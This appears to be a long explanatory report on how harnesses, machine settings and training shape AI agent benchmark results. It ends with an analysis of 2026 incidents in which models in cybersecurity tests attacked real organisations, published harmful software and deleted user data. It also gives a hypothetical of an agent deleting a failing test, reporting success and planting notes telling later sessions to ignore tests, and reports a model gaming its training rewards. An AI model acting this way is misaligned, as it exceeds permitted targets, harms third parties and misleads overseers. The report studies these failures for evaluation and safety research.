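The formula also treats the harnesses as a fair sample of those people might use. HAL's generalist harness may not belong in that sample, at least for programming. If a technical fault caused o4-mini's collapse, fixing it would shrink the interaction and raise the reliability without changing any model. The low figures are good evidence that HAL's data can't rank models well on some benchmarks. They are weaker evidence that the models' order depends that much on which well-made harness is used, especially since some of the controlled swaps between mature harnesses found only small differences.

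The study also compared harnesses and models as sources of variation across all nine benchmarks. The results don't show whether average scores differ more between models or between harnesses, but they give an 84% probability that harnesses differ more than models in which tasks they suit. Two harnesses can therefore get similar totals by solving different tasks, so the choice may still matter to someone with one particular kind of task.

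To rank models across many kinds of work, Hardy and colleagues recommend using more benchmarks with fewer tasks each. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Running about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. The resulting ranking had a mean rank correlation of 0.79 with four outside benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of HAL scores, though each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models. The order of many neighbouring models was still close to chance.

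### Terminal-Bench and the machine underneath

Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of command-line work, avoids one of these problems by listing pairings of model and agent tool. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, also reports scores for each pairing because the tool can greatly affect them. A reader who wants to compare the models alone then has to separate the model's effect on the score from the tool's.

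This is possible if the pairings overlap. Suppose model A scores 50 in harness X and 60 in harness Y, while model B scores 65 in Y. If the effects simply add up, models score 10 points higher in Y than in X, B scores 5 points higher than A in either harness, and B would score 55 in X. *How good is your harness?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), develops a statistical method for dividing scores between model and harness and applies it to Terminal-Bench 2.0. It finds that choosing the best harness gains about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses work better with some models than with others. The second finding limits the first, since B's predicted 55 is wrong if B works unusually well in Y. The first finding also depends on which models and harnesses are in the sample, as do the shares in the controlled grids.

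A third factor that affects a score is the machine on which the harness runs the model's commands. In Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores differed by 6 percentage points between the machine settings with the most and least resources (p < 0.01). According to ZenML's summary of the study, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic tried six settings. Extra resources, up to about three times what a task specified, mainly prevented crashes unrelated to the agent's work. Beyond that, agents began to solve tasks they could not solve before.

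Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where it ran 227 problems ten times each. Raising memory to five times the baseline increased the score by 1.54 points. A smaller effect is expected because SWE-bench tasks need less memory.

The memory limit can change the ranking as well as the scores, because models approach the same task differently. Some begin a data task by installing large software libraries and can run out of memory before they write any of the solution, while others write the calculation from scratch. A tight limit favours writing from scratch, and a generous one may favour installing libraries. An unused environment variable had a similar hidden influence on the comparison of compiler settings.

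Two teams that use the same nominal limit may enforce it differently. Rentier Digital's *The AI Model You Chose Was Picked by a Server* reports that the service behind the public Terminal-Bench leaderboard let a task briefly exceed its memory limit, while Anthropic's setup stopped the task at once. Anthropic proposed giving each task a guaranteed minimum and a hard limit, close enough together that the difference barely affects scores. The makers of Terminal-Bench have since adopted Anthropic's calibration method. For version 4.0, they ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose settings that did not affect the final results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

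Large changes in scores can also leave a ranking almost unchanged. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, yet the rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.958. The repairs therefore mattered much more for measuring how many tasks an agent could do than for identifying the best agent.

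### Three ways to compare models

An evaluator can run all the models in one harness, run all of them in several, or run each in the harness that suits it best, and these three designs measure different things.

| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed harness | The order of the models in that harness | Whether the order would hold in another |
| Several harnesses, with every model in each | How far the order depends on the harness | The order in harnesses unlike those in the test |
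| Each model's best pairing | Which finished agent does best | How much of a lead comes from the model |

HAL mostly used the first design, on the assumption that models and harnesses were only loosely coupled. In December 2025 its team reported a case that put the assumption in doubt, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. CORE-Bench Hard asks an agent to reproduce results from 45 scientific papers with the original code. HAL had used a harness called CORE-Agent for it, until the researcher Nicholas Carlini submitted runs in Claude Code. These are the percentages solved, with each model's better effort setting in CORE-Agent:

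| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 |

Opus 4.1 ranks first in one harness and last in the other. Its score changed by nine points, which is only four papers and could be noise, but Opus 4.5 gained 36 points, which is far too many to be noise. This benchmark had the highest inter-harness reliability in the later study, at 0.852. That figure measures agreement over 34 models of very unequal ability, so it is little help in choosing between a few good ones. The HAL team was unsure of the cause. It suggested that newer Claude models might be tuned for Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, might now be hurting performance. HAL has since paused adding new models to concentrate on measuring how reliably agents behave.

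Running every model in one fixed harness is still the easiest way to get a clean comparison, and it suits a team that has already chosen its harness and wants to know which model to use. For anyone else, the result only ranks the models within that harness. Zhang and colleagues give an example from SWE-bench Pro, where six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard harness called SEAL. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code. If a leaderboard had compared that higher score with its rivals' SEAL scores, a reader could easily have mistaken the change of harness for a better model.

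Only the design with several harnesses can support a general claim that one model is better than another, but it is expensive. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that running Claude Opus 4.1 alone on Online Mind2Web would cost about $20,000, and left it out. Evaluators can offset the cost of extra harnesses by using fewer tasks, as in the invented example above, but they first have to check that each harness works properly with each model. Otherwise a bug will look like an interaction between model and harness.

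Buyers usually want the best pairing of model and harness, and companies tend to publish scores for such pairings. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, compares companies' own SWE-bench Verified scores with scores from mini-SWE-agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63.7% in its maker's harness and 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% and 64.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2% and 74.2%. The gap was smaller for the newer models, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Because of these gaps, a company's own score for one model is not comparable with a mini-SWE-agent score for another.

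Picking the best pairing also inflates its score. If five harnesses are equally good for a model and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest of the five will be about 3.5 points too high on average. A developer who tries many harnesses will therefore tend to report a more inflated score than one who tries two. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the harness on half of the tasks and reporting the score on the other half, and by giving every model the same number of harnesses to choose from.

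## Models trained in a harness, and harnesses written by models

A company that reports a model's score in its native harness may also have trained the model there. HAL's team suspected something similar when Claude Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. An evaluator can run such a model in a different harness, but the habits it learned in the old one stay in its weights. Some agents now also rewrite parts of their own harness, so the software around a model may include code that a model wrote.

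### How a harness gets into the weights

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task inside a harness. Training software then scores the result and adjusts the model's weights to make outputs like those in the better attempts more likely.

Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, trains its models in the harness its customers use. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company took Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, trained it further on code, and then ran reinforcement learning in that harness, with tools equivalent to the product's. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that a later model, Composer 2.5, was trained the same way.

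Suppose the training task is the web shop's failing discount test and the model makes eight attempts. Three pass and score 1, and five fail and score 0, so the average is 0.375. In the simplest version of the method, each attempt's weight is its score minus that average. Training makes everything the model wrote in the three passing attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.625, and everything it wrote in the other five less likely, with a weight of −0.375. If two of the failures came from edits in a format that the harness rejected, that format also becomes less likely. After many thousands of tasks, the model will tend to write this harness's tool names and edit formats, even though no one stated a rule. Such habits would explain why Qwen3.8-27B kept calling a `read` tool that Goose doesn't have.

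Cursor also rewards and penalises behaviour that matters only in its product. For example, Composer loses reward if it creates a to-do list and leaves items unfinished. At one point in training, the model began to do everything through the terminal instead of using its other tools, and the company says it occasionally adds rewards to correct this kind of behaviour. So when Composer chooses the search tool over a terminal command, the reason may be a product decision that was trained into its weights.

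Cursor has moved part of context management into training. When a task outgrows the context window, the model writes a summary and continues from it. The reward for the finished task applies to every token the model writes, including the summaries, so training makes the model less likely to write summaries that omit something important. Cursor found that this led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than a separate summarising prompt. The harness still has to start the new context and put the summary in it.

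OpenAI makes similar statements about its Codex models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* strongly recommends its own editing tool, `apply_patch`, because the model "has been trained to excel at this diff format". A diff lists the lines to remove and the lines to add, so the repair to the discount rule would look roughly like this:

```
-    if total > 100:
+    if total >= 100:
```

Claude Code's editing tool instead replaces one string with another, according to *Chapter 6*, sugarforever's online description of both programs. OpenAI's guide says that other custom tools can work with its model but need more tuning. It also tells developers to delete any instruction to announce a plan at the start, because announcing one may make the model stop before the work is done. Many generic harnesses ask for a plan, which could make this model perform worse for reasons unrelated to its programming ability.

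Training teaches the model only its side of the interface. The developer's harness must still apply the patches the model writes, as OpenAI tells people who build their own harness. The model comes to depend on a particular harness, much as compiled C code depends on a particular runtime.

Cursor later began retraining Composer on sessions with real users, which also undermines an assumption behind every swap test, that the model stays fixed between runs. In a live comparison, the retraining raised the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's post, the interval between new versions is five hours. An evaluator who tests the harness on consecutive days may therefore be testing two different sets of weights.

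According to the same summary, the model learned to write broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards. The usual check of a malformed call would correctly attribute the bad text to the model. But the model had learned to write it because of how Cursor scored its sessions, and a better tool description would not have helped.

### Native against generic harnesses

If this training matters much, a model should solve more tasks in its native harness than in a generic one. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested this by running Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's agent kit, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's, and both models in deepagents, a generic harness. The tests ran on a platform that Arjmandi's company, evolutionID, built to run several harnesses, so the company has a stake in whether customers need a native one. The 80 tasks came from the company's private code and from programming contests held after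 the models' training data ended. Each combination of model and harness attempted each task twice.

| Model | Tasks | Native (% solved) | Generic (% solved) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | All 80 | 48.8 | 50.0 | −1.25 (−10.0 to +7.5) |
| Opus 4.8 | 61 from private code | 37.7 | 46.7 | −9.0 (−17.2 to −0.8) |
| Opus 4.8 | 19 from contests | 84.2 | 60.5 | +23.7 (+2.6 to +44.7) |
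| GPT-5.5 | All 80 | 55.6 | 54.4 | +1.25 (−4.4 to +6.9) |
| GPT-5.5 | 61 from private code | 41.8 | 40.2 | +1.6 (−5.7 to +9.0) |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 from contests | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Neither model scores higher on average in its own harness, though the intervals are wide enough to include an advantage of several points or a loss. The selection of tasks also matters. Arjmandi first ran 256 tasks once in each of the two native pairings, then included all 24 tasks on which the pairings had different outcomes in the final set of 80. These tasks make up 30% of the final set, compared with 9% of the original.

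The average for Opus 4.8 combines opposite effects on private-code and contest tasks, which could matter to anyone whose work resembles one kind more than the other. When Arjmandi shuffled the "private code" and "contest" labels among the tasks, a contrast this large came up only three times in a thousand. But Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and nobody can now reconstruct how many other splits could have been chosen. The contest result is based on 38 attempts in each harness, with 32 successes in the native harness and 23 in the generic one. A new study that fixes the split in advance would be more informative than any further analysis of these data.

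The two harnesses differed more clearly in how the agent worked. With Opus 4.8, the agent made a median of 90.5 tool calls per session in the generic harness, against 44.5 in the native one, and it reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs, against one. In 11 of those 32 runs, it had already written a correct repair when time ran out. A grader that checks only the repair would count these 11 as successes, even though a user would still be waiting for the agent to finish. Arjmandi estimates that each solved task cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much in the generic harness with Opus 4.8 and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. The Opus figure is uncertain because 58 runs on the Anthropic account have no usage records. Depending on which harness incurred their cost, the true ratio could be between 0.7 and 2.3.

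A comparison with more models found larger gaps. Ramp, which sells business software, ran models in their native harnesses and in one that offers only a command line. micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, reanalysed the results for 13 of them and remarked that sellers of such software will use anything that gets attention for promotion. Ramp therefore had a reason to prefer a striking chart, although it doesn't follow that its numbers are wrong. These are the three largest losses and the three smallest, with each model's score on Artificial Analysis's general index of capability:

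| Model | Capability index | Native (% solved) | Generic (% solved) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4 | 42.6 | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4 | 60.6 | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4 | 55.4 | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6 | 57.8 | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4 | 73.0 | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8 | 71.2 | +3.4 |

micjm's explanation is that more capable models lose less. Across the 13 models, capability accounts for 30% of the variation in the change, and if there were no real relation, one this strong would appear about 5% of the time (p = 0.051). That is weak evidence. It does agree with what Fan and colleagues found when they took planning and file tools away from the Nemotron models, where only the smallest suffered much. But GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same capability score, and one lost 9.8 points while the other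 lost 0.8, so something else must be at work.

The size of the loss may depend on the developer. Two of the three largest losses were in OpenAI's models, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, had found similar losses in older OpenAI models. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 solved 54.7% of the tasks in Codex and 50.5% in a generic terminal harness. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini dropped from 50.7% to 38.3%, GPT-5.4 nano from 52.1% to 37.4%, and GPT-5 by 25 points. In the GPT-5.4 family too, the smaller models depended more on the native harness.

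All of this fits two explanations equally well. OpenAI's models may have learned to rely on Codex's tools, or Codex may be a better harness than a bare command line for any model. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to run another company's model in Codex. If that model gains just as much, the gain comes from the harness. If only OpenAI's models gain, the gain depends on the combination of model and harness, and training is a plausible reason.

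*FrontierHarness Eval*, a small test by Runta, ran Kimi K3 in 12 configurations on Runta's own computing service, with 30 trials in each. Kimi K3 passed 20 trials in OpenAI's Codex, 19 in Claude Code and 17 in Kimi Code, which its own developer makes. These results show no sign that the model does better in its own developer's harness, but chance could easily produce a difference of three passes in 30 trials.

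Even a clear interaction would not prove that training caused it, because developers also adjust their harness by hand to suit their model. A decisive test would compare the model before and after its training in the harness, running each version in both that harness and a generic one. For Composer 2, anyone can run the earlier version, because the weights of Kimi K2.5 are public. But Cursor offers Composer 2.5 only through its own products, so outsiders can measure only the model and harness together.

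### A habit that outlived its prompt

A harness setting can also affect a model's weights by accident. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI looked more closely a few months later, when GPT-5.4 mentioned these creatures even more often.

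ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, each with its own system prompt. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as everywhere else. The Nerdy prompt, as far as OpenAI quotes it, asks for playful language and doesn't mention goblins, and the word was also becoming more common in responses without that prompt. The Nerdy personality's high share is therefore not enough to show that its prompt was the cause.

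OpenAI traced this to training. To teach the model the Nerdy style, it had used a reward that scored how well a response fitted the personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same problem. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI then probably made the problem worse by reusing its models' responses as examples for later training. It found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5.

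This is good evidence, though OpenAI didn't report retraining the model without that reward, which would settle the question. GPT-5.5 also supports the explanation. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt, even though OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and never offered it with GPT-5.5.

Swap tests would have given different results at different times. With GPT-5.4, removing the Nerdy prompt would have removed most of the goblins, so the prompt was a trigger. GPT-5.5 had no such prompt to remove, and any test an outsider could run would have pointed to the model. Swap tests can show whether a behaviour currently depends on the model or the harness, but finding out where it came from requires the training records, which usually only the developer has.

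OpenAI also added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex as a stopgap. An evaluator who moved GPT-5.5 from Codex to a generic harness could see goblins appear and conclude that the generic harness had caused them, when Codex's instruction had been suppressing them. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone can check this case. For other habits, an evaluator should read the native harness's instructions and look for oddly specific prohibitions, because one may be the only public sign of a problem in the weights.

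### Models that write harness code

Engineers usually improve a harness by reading the logs of failed runs, changing something and trying again. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, handed this work to a coding agent. They write the goal as

*H*\* = arg max over *H* of E[*r*(τ, *x*)]

Here *x* is a task, τ is the complete record of one run, *r* is the score of that run and E is the average over tasks and runs. The search looks for the harness *H* with the highest average score while the model inside it stays the same. It goes like this:

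1. A coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, looks through a folder that holds the code, scores and logs of every harness so far.
2. It works out why earlier versions failed and writes one or more new ones, each a single Python file.
3. The search software runs the fixed model in each new harness on a set of practice tasks.
4. It saves the new code, scores and logs in the folder, and the cycle starts again.

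A typical search tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds. The coding agent never sees the results on the final test.

On three text-classification tasks with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the resulting harness averaged 48.6% correct, against 40.9% for the best human-designed harness. It also added less than a quarter as much text to the model's input. Most of the gain came from one task, predicting criminal charges from case descriptions, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. The new harness was slightly worse at predicting chemical ingredients, with 14% correct against 16%.

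The coding agent needed full logs to do well. In one comparison, its best harness reached 41.3% when the agent could see only the code and scores of earlier versions, and 56.7% when it could also see the full logs. Lee and colleagues describe how the agent used the logs to notice that an earlier version had changed two things at once, and then to separate them. Evaluators face the same attribution problem, and they also need more than a score to solve it.

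A harness from such a search could be good in general or good only for the model used in the search. Lee and colleagues tested one mathematics harness on 200 olympiad-level problems with five models that had played no part in the search. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points on average, so at least that harness carries over to other models. *Self-Harness* (2026), from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, starts from the opposite idea, that each model fails in its own way. The agent examines its own failures, proposes small changes to its harness and keeps a change only if it passes regression tests, which check that what worked before still works. Three models improved on three benchmarks, including on tasks held back from the search, by up to 132% in relative terms. The starting point was a minimal harness, though, and controlled swaps have already shown how much a minimal harness can lower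 performance.

Such gains may come from making an existing ability dependable or from adding a new one. A model that solves a task in one attempt out of ten has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. If a new harness raises its success rate to eight in ten, the model could already do the task, and the harness has made it more reliable. If the model never succeeded in the old harness, however often it tried, but succeeds in the new one, the new harness has added an ability. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) applies this test to harnesses from Meta-Harness by running the old and new versions repeatedly on the same tasks. Cursor tested changes to the weights in a similar way and found that training raised both Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts.

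Searching for a harness also risks overfitting to the benchmark, for the same reason that picking the best of several ready-made harnesses inflates a score. *TransHarness* (2026) addresses this problem by seeking harnesses that transfer beyond the benchmark used in the search.

In the most extreme case, the model writes code that replaces it in the agent. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (*AutoHarness*, 2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a harness that checks moves in text-based games. After a few rounds of corrections, the harness prevented every illegal move in 145 games, and Flash then played better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Next they had Flash write a complete player in code. On 16 one-player games, this code earned a higher average reward than Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.2 at high effort, without calling a language model during play.

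### Who owns a later action

No model runs during play, so an account of who makes each decision would correctly assign every move of that game player to the harness. But it would leave out the influence of the language model that wrote every rule the player follows, since a different model would have written different rules.

Less extreme cases are harder. Suppose the web-shop agent may edit its own tools. On Monday a huge test log fills its context window, so the agent changes the harness to keep only the last 20 lines of any log, which helps. On Friday the discount test fails, but the harness cuts the line that shows which calculation is faulty, because it is 25th from the end. The agent deletes the test and reports success.

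On Friday, the harness cut the log and the model chose to delete the test. On Monday, the model chose the rule for cutting the log. Investigators can examine each of these steps with a separate comparison if someone saved every version of the harness and the starting point of each session.

| What the evaluator wants to know | What to run |
|---|---|
| Did Monday's edit contribute to the deletion? | Friday's task with the same model and the harness from before the edit |
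| Would other models also delete the test when the log is cut? | Friday's task with another model and the edited harness |
| Does this model tend to make harmful edits? | Monday's session several times from its starting point |

The last comparison is easy to forget because on Friday the edit looks like any other line of harness code. It matters most to a developer deciding whether to let the model edit its tools again. One bad edit in a single session is weak evidence of how often the model would make bad edits.

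The model that edits a harness can also be different from the model that later runs in it. In Meta-Harness, Opus 4.6 wrote the code and gpt-oss-120b worked inside it. The same happens when a company upgrades the model but keeps the tools and notes the previous model left. It would then be false to say that "the model did this to itself", so the saved history should record which model and version made each change.

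Notes can have the same effect as code. Codex automatically adds project instructions from files named `AGENTS.md` to the model's input, and OpenAI says it trained the model to follow them closely. An agent that can write to such a file can therefore instruct later sessions. If it writes "the discount test is unreliable, ignore it" on Monday, the model may ignore the test on Friday because it was trained to follow the file.

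A sensible convention is to count an edit as part of the harness once the agent saves it, and to record separately who wrote it and who or what accepted it. *Self-Harness* accepts edits that pass a regression test. If that test included no long logs, it would not catch an edit that fails on them, and the people who chose the test would share responsibility for the failure. Racket's rule about which module owns a contract is a similar convention.

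### Absorbed or redesigned

McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, expects this boundary to keep moving in one direction, as training moves more of the harness's functions into models' weights and engineers delete the parts that are no longer needed. McAteer expects what remains to serve people's attention instead of the model. The best example is step-by-step reasoning, which was a prompting technique in 2022 and which OpenAI had trained into a model by the end of 2024. Composer's summaries and the good results of strong models with a bare command line also support this view.

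Zhang and colleagues reply that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code rather than removing them as its models improved. They also cite an automatic search that raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0% by changing only the harness, so a strong model could still gain from a better harness. Their third point, that a harness's assumptions about its model go out of date quickly, is weaker, because one would expect the same if models were taking over what the harness used to do.

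The two sides are partly talking about different components. Training can move decisions into the model, such as which format to use, what to put in a summary or when to make a plan, but the harness still has to execute the commands. Permissions would be weaker if they moved into the weights. A model that has learned to stay inside the project folder will usually stay there, but a harness that blocks every other folder will stop it when it tries to leave. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* takes a similar middle position, in which some behaviour moves into the model and the harness remains.

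Some decisions can move between the harness and the model, and nobody outside the developer can easily tell when they have. McAteer quotes Lukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the Transformer design behind today's language models, on why agents suddenly improved so much around Christmas 2025. The harness had changed, the later stages of training had changed a little and new base models had arrived, and Kaiser found it "not that easy to pin down what did it". An evaluator can at least find out which parts of a harness a given model still needs by removing them one at a time, but must repeat the test for each new model.

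## Safety tests and the 2026 cybersecurity incidents

Most of the comparisons so far measured skill, usually as the share of tasks an agent completed. Safety tests also measure conduct, meaning what an agent does when it could finish its task by harming someone. A harness that barely changes an agent's skill might still change its conduct.

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had gained access to the systems of real organisations during tests that should have involved only practice machines. Anthropic has published the most detail. In July it mainly blamed the set-up of the tests, but by September it had run experiments on the records of the incidents and concluded that the models had also behaved badly.

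### What came from the test and what came from the model

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's machine. An outside firm, Irregular, built the practice machines. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did. Four models reached outside systems:

- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.
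- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs, and in at least one it deleted user data.
- An unreleased research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for the target and got into an unrelated company's system.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by accident, then got into a third party's machine.

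Several parties contributed to these incidents, so it helps to list the contributions separately, as with the decisions in Codex.

| Contribution | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The false statement that there was no internet access | Anthropic's prompt |
| The open connection | The practice environment, after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular |
| No list of permitted targets | Anthropic's prompt |
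| A fictional company with a real company's name (Opus 4.7) | Irregular's scenario |
| A command for giving up that did not work (Opus 4.6) | Anthropic's harness |
| The choice to attack outside systems | The model |

The false statement and the open connection both contributed to the damage. Without a connection, the model could not have reached anyone, and Anthropic thinks it might have acted differently if it had known it was online. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Like the lost write in C, this fault occurred in a gap between two parties' rules.

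In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had followed their instructions but had been given a false description of their situation, and Anthropic called their mistake arguably reasonable.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) still gives the configuration error as the immediate cause, but adds two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, which means reading evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also regretted its earlier claims about what the models had believed, because it had based them on what the models wrote about their beliefs.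 This revision went against the company's own interest, so it deserves some extra credit.

### Replays with altered evidence

To test its new verdict, Anthropic cut off each record shortly before a harmful step, changed something the model had seen, and let the same model continue many times. These are some of the results:

| Model | Change to the record | Went ahead, unchanged record | Went ahead, changed record |
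|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the target was on the public internet | About 45% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the company was long established | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |
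| Research model | An invented name in place of the real company's | 94.5% | 100% |
| Research model | A sentence in its own reasoning that the company was real | 94.5% | 0% |

The first row is the best evidence of recklessness. The stronger signs led Mythos 5 to write that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, yet it went ahead about as often. Although a false setting can excuse a model that has no reason to doubt it, it is a poor excuse once the model has written down its doubt. Even after the plain statement, Mythos 5 looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22% of replays, though it left the real repository alone.

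Opus 4.7's reasoning, by contrast, already described the company as real but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Evidence about permission changed its behaviour a great deal, and most of what it still did after the notice was read-only. The missing list of permitted targets therefore probably mattered more in this incident than the false statement about the internet.

The research model's case shows the risk of judging conduct from a single run. The model stopped on its own after recognising a real company, and in July Anthropic counted this as an encouraging sign. In replays from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later in the other replays, but Anthropic does not know how likely that was.

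The evidence for biased reasoning is weaker than it first looks. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only 1% of its actions. But the fresh copies had not read the prompt, in which Anthropic falsely said there was no internet access. Anyone who trusted that statement would read the evidence differently, so the gap reflects both the model's bias and the false statement. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when told that the operators would not read its answer (27% of the time, compared with 13%), and the false statement does not explain this difference. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity but considers the results inconclusive.

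In July Anthropic thought a clearer prompt would probably have prevented the incidents. When the researchers inserted a reminder to touch only the named targets directly before Mythos 5's next step, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and that step, it stopped in only 40%. A rule at the top of the prompt could therefore lose its effect over a run of nearly 2,000 actions, although it might also have kept the model from going beyond the named targets in the first place.

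A working way to abandon the task would probably have helped. When Anthropic gave the research model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, the model used it in every replay within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, and each attempt failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. Attacking a third party afterwards was still wrong, but the harness had blocked the better choice of abandoning the task.

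### The same records with other models

The misconfiguration triggered all four incidents. To test whether the models were also disposed to behave this way, Anthropic gave the same records to other models, a comparison that hardly anyone made for Grok. It started nine Claude models at the points just before the harmful steps and counted how often each declined to proceed on its next turn.

| Record | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
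|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 23% | 100% | About 85% |
| Research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | About 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 17% | About 48% | About 82% |

Within each row, every model faced the same false setting, so the differences must come from the models. The results also depend on the record, since Opus 5 always held back in one and almost never in another. The comparison is a little unfair to the original models, because Anthropic chose these records for those models' mistakes, and each record contains the original model's own reasoning up to that point. All nine models also come from one developer, so the results can't show how a typical model would behave.

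Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise so that each model could start from the beginning. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, Mythos 5.1 in 33%, Opus 5 in 31% and Sonnet 5, which had the lowest rate, in 12%. These figures are hard to apply to real systems because the harness included an automated auditor, a model that simulates the environment and tries to bring out bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the tested model had also correctly concluded that something about its situation was fake.

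METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI, had warned in March that a model's awareness of being tested might weaken the results of Anthropic's alignment tests. In these incidents, that awareness may have had the opposite effect, making the models look worse than they are. METR has since agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

A training comparison provides some evidence that does not depend on the absolute rates. Partway through training Mythos 5, Anthropic made a version with extra exercises that rewarded only accepting that a task was impossible. It released a version without them, partly because employees found that one more usable. Later it trained another branch with a broader set of such exercises and compared it with the released model on simulated scenarios, scoring biased reasoning from 1 (none) to 10. The released model averaged about 4.1 and the other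 branch about 2.8. Both were trained from the same starting point and tested in the same way, so the difference must be in the weights. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave the exercises out, but it has found no single cause for the biased reasoning.

How often a model misbehaves also depends on how often it meets such a situation. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found harmful access in six, or about one in 23,500. Mythos 5's rate in the simulation was 82%. The simulation gave the model an impossible task every time, while few of the ordinary runs would have combined a blocked target with an open connection. Neither number is the model's overall rate of misconduct. A test of a few hundred ordinary runs would probably have missed the problem.

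### The accounts from Google and Meta

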